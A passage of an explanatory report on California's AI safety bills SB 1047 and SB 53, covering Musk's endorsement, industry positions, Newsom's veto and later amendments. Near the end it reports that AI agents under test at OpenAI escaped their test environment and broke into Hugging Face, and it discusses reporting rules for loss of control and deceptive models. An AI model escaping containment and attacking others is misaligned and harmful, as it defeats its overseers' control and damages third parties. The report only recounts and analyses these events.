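Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the "effective accelerationism" movement, whose supporters want AI to develop as fast as possible, objected on different grounds. He saw state power over AI as a greater danger than AI itself. This objection doesn't depend on Musk's motives, so evidence of his sincerity can't rebut it.

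A reply to Verdon has to draw on the bill's terms. At a town hall that Transformer's *Wiener* covered, Wiener said he had rejected proposals to require licences for training large models, because he did not want the government deciding which models companies could train. Under the bill, the attorney general could still have asked a court to block a release. Someone who distrusts the state with any such power would oppose the bill even if its other terms were mild, and Musk offered no argument against that view in his post.

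### Why one post led to opposite conclusions

People could read the post in opposite ways without reasoning badly, as a small calculation with invented probabilities shows. Suppose two readers each start out thinking the bill has a 50 percent chance of being good for the public.

The trusting reader believes that Musk cares about safety and knows the subject. She thinks there was a 60 percent chance that he would endorse the bill if it was good, and a 20 percent chance if it was bad. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, his post raises her confidence that the bill is good from 50 percent to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 75 percent.

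The suspicious reader believes that Musk backs laws that shield his companies, and that such laws are usually bad for everyone else. He therefore puts the chance that Musk would endorse the bill at 20 percent if it was good and 40 percent if it was bad. By the same formula, the endorsement lowers the reader's probability that the bill was good from 50 percent to 33 percent.

If the suspicious reader studies the thresholds and decides that the bill would not have shielded xAI, he might lower his 40 percent to 20. The endorsement is then equally likely either way, so he goes back to 50 percent, not up to 75. Refuting the moat charge only stops the post from counting against the bill. For the post to count in the bill's favour, he would also need to trust Musk's judgement. Aaronson seems to have held a similar view, though he supported the bill, since he listed Musk's endorsement with the words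 "for whatever that's worth".

### Were the two camps consistent?

Andreessen Horowitz argued in a single letter that nearly every major developer had concerns about the bill and that it would handicap startups "to the benefit of big tech". Both statements can be true, because a rule can burden every company and still help the largest if it burdens their smaller competitors more. The large companies might also have misjudged their own interests.

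The claim that big companies were behind the bill is harder to defend. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by a tech industry coalition, lists trade groups that opposed the bill and quotes an opponent who called it "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps". Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* alleged a "hidden hand of Big Tech" behind many initiatives of this kind. Wiener answered this charge at the town hall, saying that the big companies had "not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly".

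The opponents also disagreed about whom the bill would burden. Chamber of Progress complained that it went easier on "derivative models", which it said large companies favour, while Andreessen Horowitz complained that it would apply to startups because they build derivative models. Ball argued that safety advocates, not big companies, stood to gain, through influence over the rules and jobs enforcing them. Neither the industry's opposition nor the disagreement among opponents is evidence against his argument.

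Alexander claimed that opposition to the bill from three of the biggest AI companies proved the capture theory "exactly wrong." Their opposition showed only that they didn't want the bill, which doesn't quite prove that it wouldn't have helped them.

Supporters had a similar difficulty, because they treated both opposition and support from companies as evidence in the bill's favor. By that reasoning, no reaction from the industry could count against it. In mid-August, Lovely cited the industry's "nearly uniform opposition" as a sign that the bill threatened its interests. He argued that a licensing system might suit established companies, but "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". He did not expect any major company besides Anthropic to support the bill, and Musk's post came less than two weeks later. Other supporters then offered Musk and Anthropic as proof that the bill was moderate.

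In his press releases, Wiener called the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure" that put into law what the largest companies had already promised, and a few lines later quoted Hinton asking for "legislation with real teeth". These descriptions are compatible, because a law can require little of companies beyond their existing promises and still punish them for breaking those promises. A company might then object to the punishment but not the promise, which would explain why some companies that had made such commitments fought the bill.

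## Why did Governor Newsom veto the bill, and where did the companies stand afterwards?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. He said this was partly because the bill regulated too little, whereas most opponents had complained that it regulated too much. Many supporters did not believe his explanation.

### The veto message

Newsom began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. For him, the main question was whether a law should single out models by the cost and computing power needed to build them or by the risks they pose.

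Newsom thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or worse. CalChamber had made a similar point in August. It is a fair point, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and so reproduce some of the large model's abilities cheaply. But a law with gaps is worse than no law only if it does harm itself, for instance by making people less careful, and Newsom gave no evidence that this one would.

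He also objected that the bill ignored where a model is used. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. Two reporters quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, gave the example of a small model that might help run an electrical grid or handle medical records while a large one answers customers' questions.

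Newsom was right that a developer's duties depended on the model and not on its use. But those duties concerned catastrophic harm, so a customer using the model to answer email would not have created extra work for the developer. Mowshowitz replied that a capable general model can be used for almost anything once it is public, so only the developer can prevent the worst outcomes. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a company that adapts an OpenAI model for paralegal work. A state can sensibly hold that company responsible for the result, but it can't expect a terrorist group that adapts a model for weapons to follow California's rules.

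Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill, that national security risks were a federal matter, saying that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

Finally, Newsom asked for rules grounded in "empirical evidence and science" that could keep pace with the technology. The bill's final text partly met the demand to keep pace, because it would have let a state agency change the computing thresholds from 2027. Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

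### Did anyone want a stricter bill?

Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom warned publicly of the bill's "chilling effect". Mowshowitz, a critic, paraphrases this as a worry about "the little guy". Bettors took the remark as a sign of a veto, and on 17 September the bill's chances on Polymarket, a prediction market, fell from 46 percent to 20 percent. If Newsom thought the bill threatened small developers, it is strange that he also faulted it for leaving out small models.

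Alexander made the objection most bluntly in Astral Codex Ten, writing that the constituency for rejecting the bill because it was too soft on small models "is zero". Opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would apply only to big companies, and supporters had gladly given them. Mowshowitz added that a broader bill would have been more likely to be vetoed.

Newsom could have told Wiener during the session that the bill covered too few models. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms "when there was time to make changes to the bill", which implies that he had not heard them in time. As the bill's author, he was disappointed by the veto, but his complaint is specific.

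Some of Newsom's allies seem to have missed his stated reason for the veto. Representative Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". She was praising him for sparing small developers, but he had just said their models might need rules.

The veto message is more coherent than its critics allowed if its main point was about how models are used. A law aimed at dangerous uses could leave harmless work alone, whatever the size of the model, and still cover a small model that helps run a power grid. On that view, SB 1047 covered some harmless work and missed some dangerous uses, so Newsom could consistently make both of the criticisms that Wiener complained about, that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

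A few readers did take Newsom at his word. Ball, who had opposed the bill, believed that Newsom sincerely wanted to regulate AI more in future, which doesn't mean Ball thought he would have signed a broader SB 1047. *California's AI contradiction*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, treated the veto message as a sound statement of principle, then accused Newsom of departing from that principle by signing an executive order on AI in March 2026.

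### Donors, investors and members of Congress

Mowshowitz proposed three other explanations for the veto: Newsom feared the bill would hurt innovation, the industry's lobbying worked, or Newsom was thinking of running for president. More than one could be true, and the public record supports the first two better than the third.

Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described an "intense lobbying campaign" by the industry and reported that OpenAI and Pelosi had urged a veto. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, called it unusual that eight members of Congress from California had intervened on a state bill.

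The evidence about donors is weaker. Ron Conway, an investor, helped organise the technology industry against the attempt to recall Newsom in 2021 and gave $200,000 to the campaign to keep him in office. According to Astral Codex Ten, Conway "apparently lobbied against the bill", as did Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, two other wealthy technology figures. Much of Alexander's account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, and he admits that he does not fully understand why Conway opposed it. A donation also does not show that the donor changed Newsom's mind, since donors often back politicians who already agree with them.

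Pelosi and the other members of Congress cited arguments from Fei-Fei Li's Fortune article against the bill, and on the day of the veto Newsom named Li to help lead a group that would advise him on better rules. Li had founded an AI startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, and Astral Codex Ten points out that Andreessen Horowitz was among its backers. She was a leading scientist with a real argument about open models, but the politicians who relied on her did not say that she was also an interested party.

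More than a hundred Hollywood figures and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had also asked Newsom to sign the bill. The poll whose wording both camps had agreed on found that majorities of Democrats (68 percent), independents (58 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) supported it. But Mowshowitz accepted that most voters had barely thought about the bill. A governor risks little by vetoing a popular bill that few voters are following, and the investors who opposed this one were following it closely.

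If the bill had threatened the whole industry, its defeat should have raised share prices. Mowshowitz checked the prices of large technology companies on 17 September, when the odds of a signature fell, and on 30 September, the first trading day after the veto. He found no substantial movement on either day, even for Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly every AI developer. This is a crude test, because traders may have expected the veto and news about the supply of quartz for chips also came out that week. It is still evidence against the more dramatic forecasts of harm to the industry. However, large companies' share prices would hardly reflect the fortunes of startups or open-weight models.

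### Musk and the decision

Newsom did not mention Musk in his veto message. Brice listed Musk among the bill's supporters but did not link his support to the outcome. Musk's endorsement was not enough to save the bill, but it may have helped a little, had no effect or done harm.

Musk's support could have hurt the bill because he and Newsom had been quarrelling in public. In July 2024 Newsom signed a law on schools and gender identity that Musk had opposed, and Musk responded by announcing that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas. Later that month Newsom criticised Musk for sharing a doctored video of Kamala Harris, then the likely Democratic candidate for president, and promised to sign a law against such material.

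Musk was therefore poorly placed to persuade a Democratic governor in an election year. But a veto would have been an odd way to spite him, because it spared xAI the cost of complying. Newsom also had enough reason to reject the bill without considering Musk, since Pelosi, OpenAI and many investors opposed it.

### The expert group and SB 53

Li led the advisory group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Alexander made clear that he expected nothing from the group.

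He was too pessimistic. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) reported in March that the group wanted companies to disclose risks, independent evaluators to test models, and the law to protect whistleblowers. All three ideas had been in SB 1047, so a group led in part by one of the bill's best-known critics had endorsed several of its aims, if not its methods. In June the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which said California should support innovation while addressing "substantial risks".

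Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report into law, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The new law kept the published safety plan, incident reports, some whistleblower protections and the proposal for a public computing cluster. It dropped or reduced the duties that would have cost developers the most.

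| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
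| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, 30 percent for later violations | $1 million |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |

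Some of these provisions disappeared only during the 2025 session. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener addressed opponents' concerns by dropping audits that would have begun in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower rules. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

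Newsom cast doubt on much of his own veto message by signing SB 53. The law kept the computing threshold, and its main duties fall on even fewer companies because of the revenue test. It does not address small, specialised models or distinguish a model that runs a power grid from one that answers email. It is also harder to update as technology changes than SB 1047 would have been. A state department will recommend updates every year, according to a press release from the Governor of California (2025), but only the Legislature can adopt them.

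The burden on developers had changed most, so the likeliest explanation is that Newsom objected in 2024 more to how much the bill demanded of them than to which models it left out. A defender could argue that he had asked for expert evidence, got it and followed it. That reasonably explains why he signed SB 53, but it doesn't justify his complaint about small models.

### Who backed the narrower law?

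Anthropic went from a hedged judgement of SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53 in 2025. Its co-founder Jack Clark had responded to the veto by calling SB 1047 "not perfect" but "a promising first step". Business groups were less united on SB 53 than they had been on SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents, while CalChamber, which had fought SB 1047 to the end, said it would oppose SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it.

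OpenAI's position on SB 53 is harder to establish. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described it as a law that the company "once fought". But the committee's summary of the opposition did not name OpenAI, and the Future of Life Institute found no public stance from the company on the bill. OpenAI may have resisted in private or through a trade group, but it did not campaign as visibly as it had in 2024.

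SB 53 also did better in the Senate, where it passed 37 to 0. After the veto, some of SB 1047's supporters had warned that the industry would regret its victory because the next bill would be harsher, but the 2025 bill was softer. Ball had suggested breaking SB 1047 into parts and asking separately about audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and SB 53 came much closer to that.

### The attack on Hugging Face and what followed

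In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack even though, as Pho reported, the state said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

This could happen because of how SB 53 defines the incidents developers must report. A developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and must report other harm if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurts nobody can meet neither condition. A developer must also report a model that deceives it, even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

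The gap came partly from the 2025 negotiations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one of the changes made for opponents limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm". SB 1047's broader definition would have included a covered model acting on its own, without a user's request, if that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The attack might have met that definition, though lawyers could have disputed whether it "demonstrably" raised the risk.

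On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin called OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. On 21 August 2024, the company had told Wiener that a state should not be regulating these risks.

OpenAI's request was narrow. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which closely matches what OpenAI's own agents had done. The rule would cover a repeat of that incident and would also bind OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI did not ask for the audits in SB 1047 or the bill's liability for failing to take reasonable care.

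Newsom went further. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, he told state agencies to study four changes to the law by 16 November:

- placing independent auditors inside the offices of large developers;
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
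- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that Newsom had vetoed some of the order's measures two years earlier. The order repeats the veto message's figure of 32 out of 50 leading companies, this time to argue for stronger rules. It also cites AI company leaders' calls for stricter regulation. Kuang reported that several of them had just endorsed a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development.

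The resulting recommendations were stricter than SB 1047 in several respects. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, whereas SB 1047 had let each developer write its own protocol. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) added that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, and that contractors would regain the whistleblower protection they had lost in 2025. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

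Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's first expert group, was by then Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and he welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation on the company's behalf. His move is a reason not to treat Anthropic and the state's advisers as wholly separate sources of opinion.

OpenAI's change of position does not prove that it was wrong about SB 1047. A company can reject a bill when a danger looks speculative and accept regulation after its own agents have attacked someone, and Ball had argued in 2024 that policy should wait for established facts. OpenAI may also have wanted a modest amendment before lawmakers wrote a harsher one. Either way, it opposed SB 1047 because of that bill's content and the evidence and politics of summer 2024, not because it had a settled view that California should not regulate frontier AI. Chamber of Progress opposed both bills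 and is a better example of fixed opposition. Anyone who cites the companies' 2024 objections as the industry's verdict on such laws has to explain why those objections should count for more than the views OpenAI expressed two years later.
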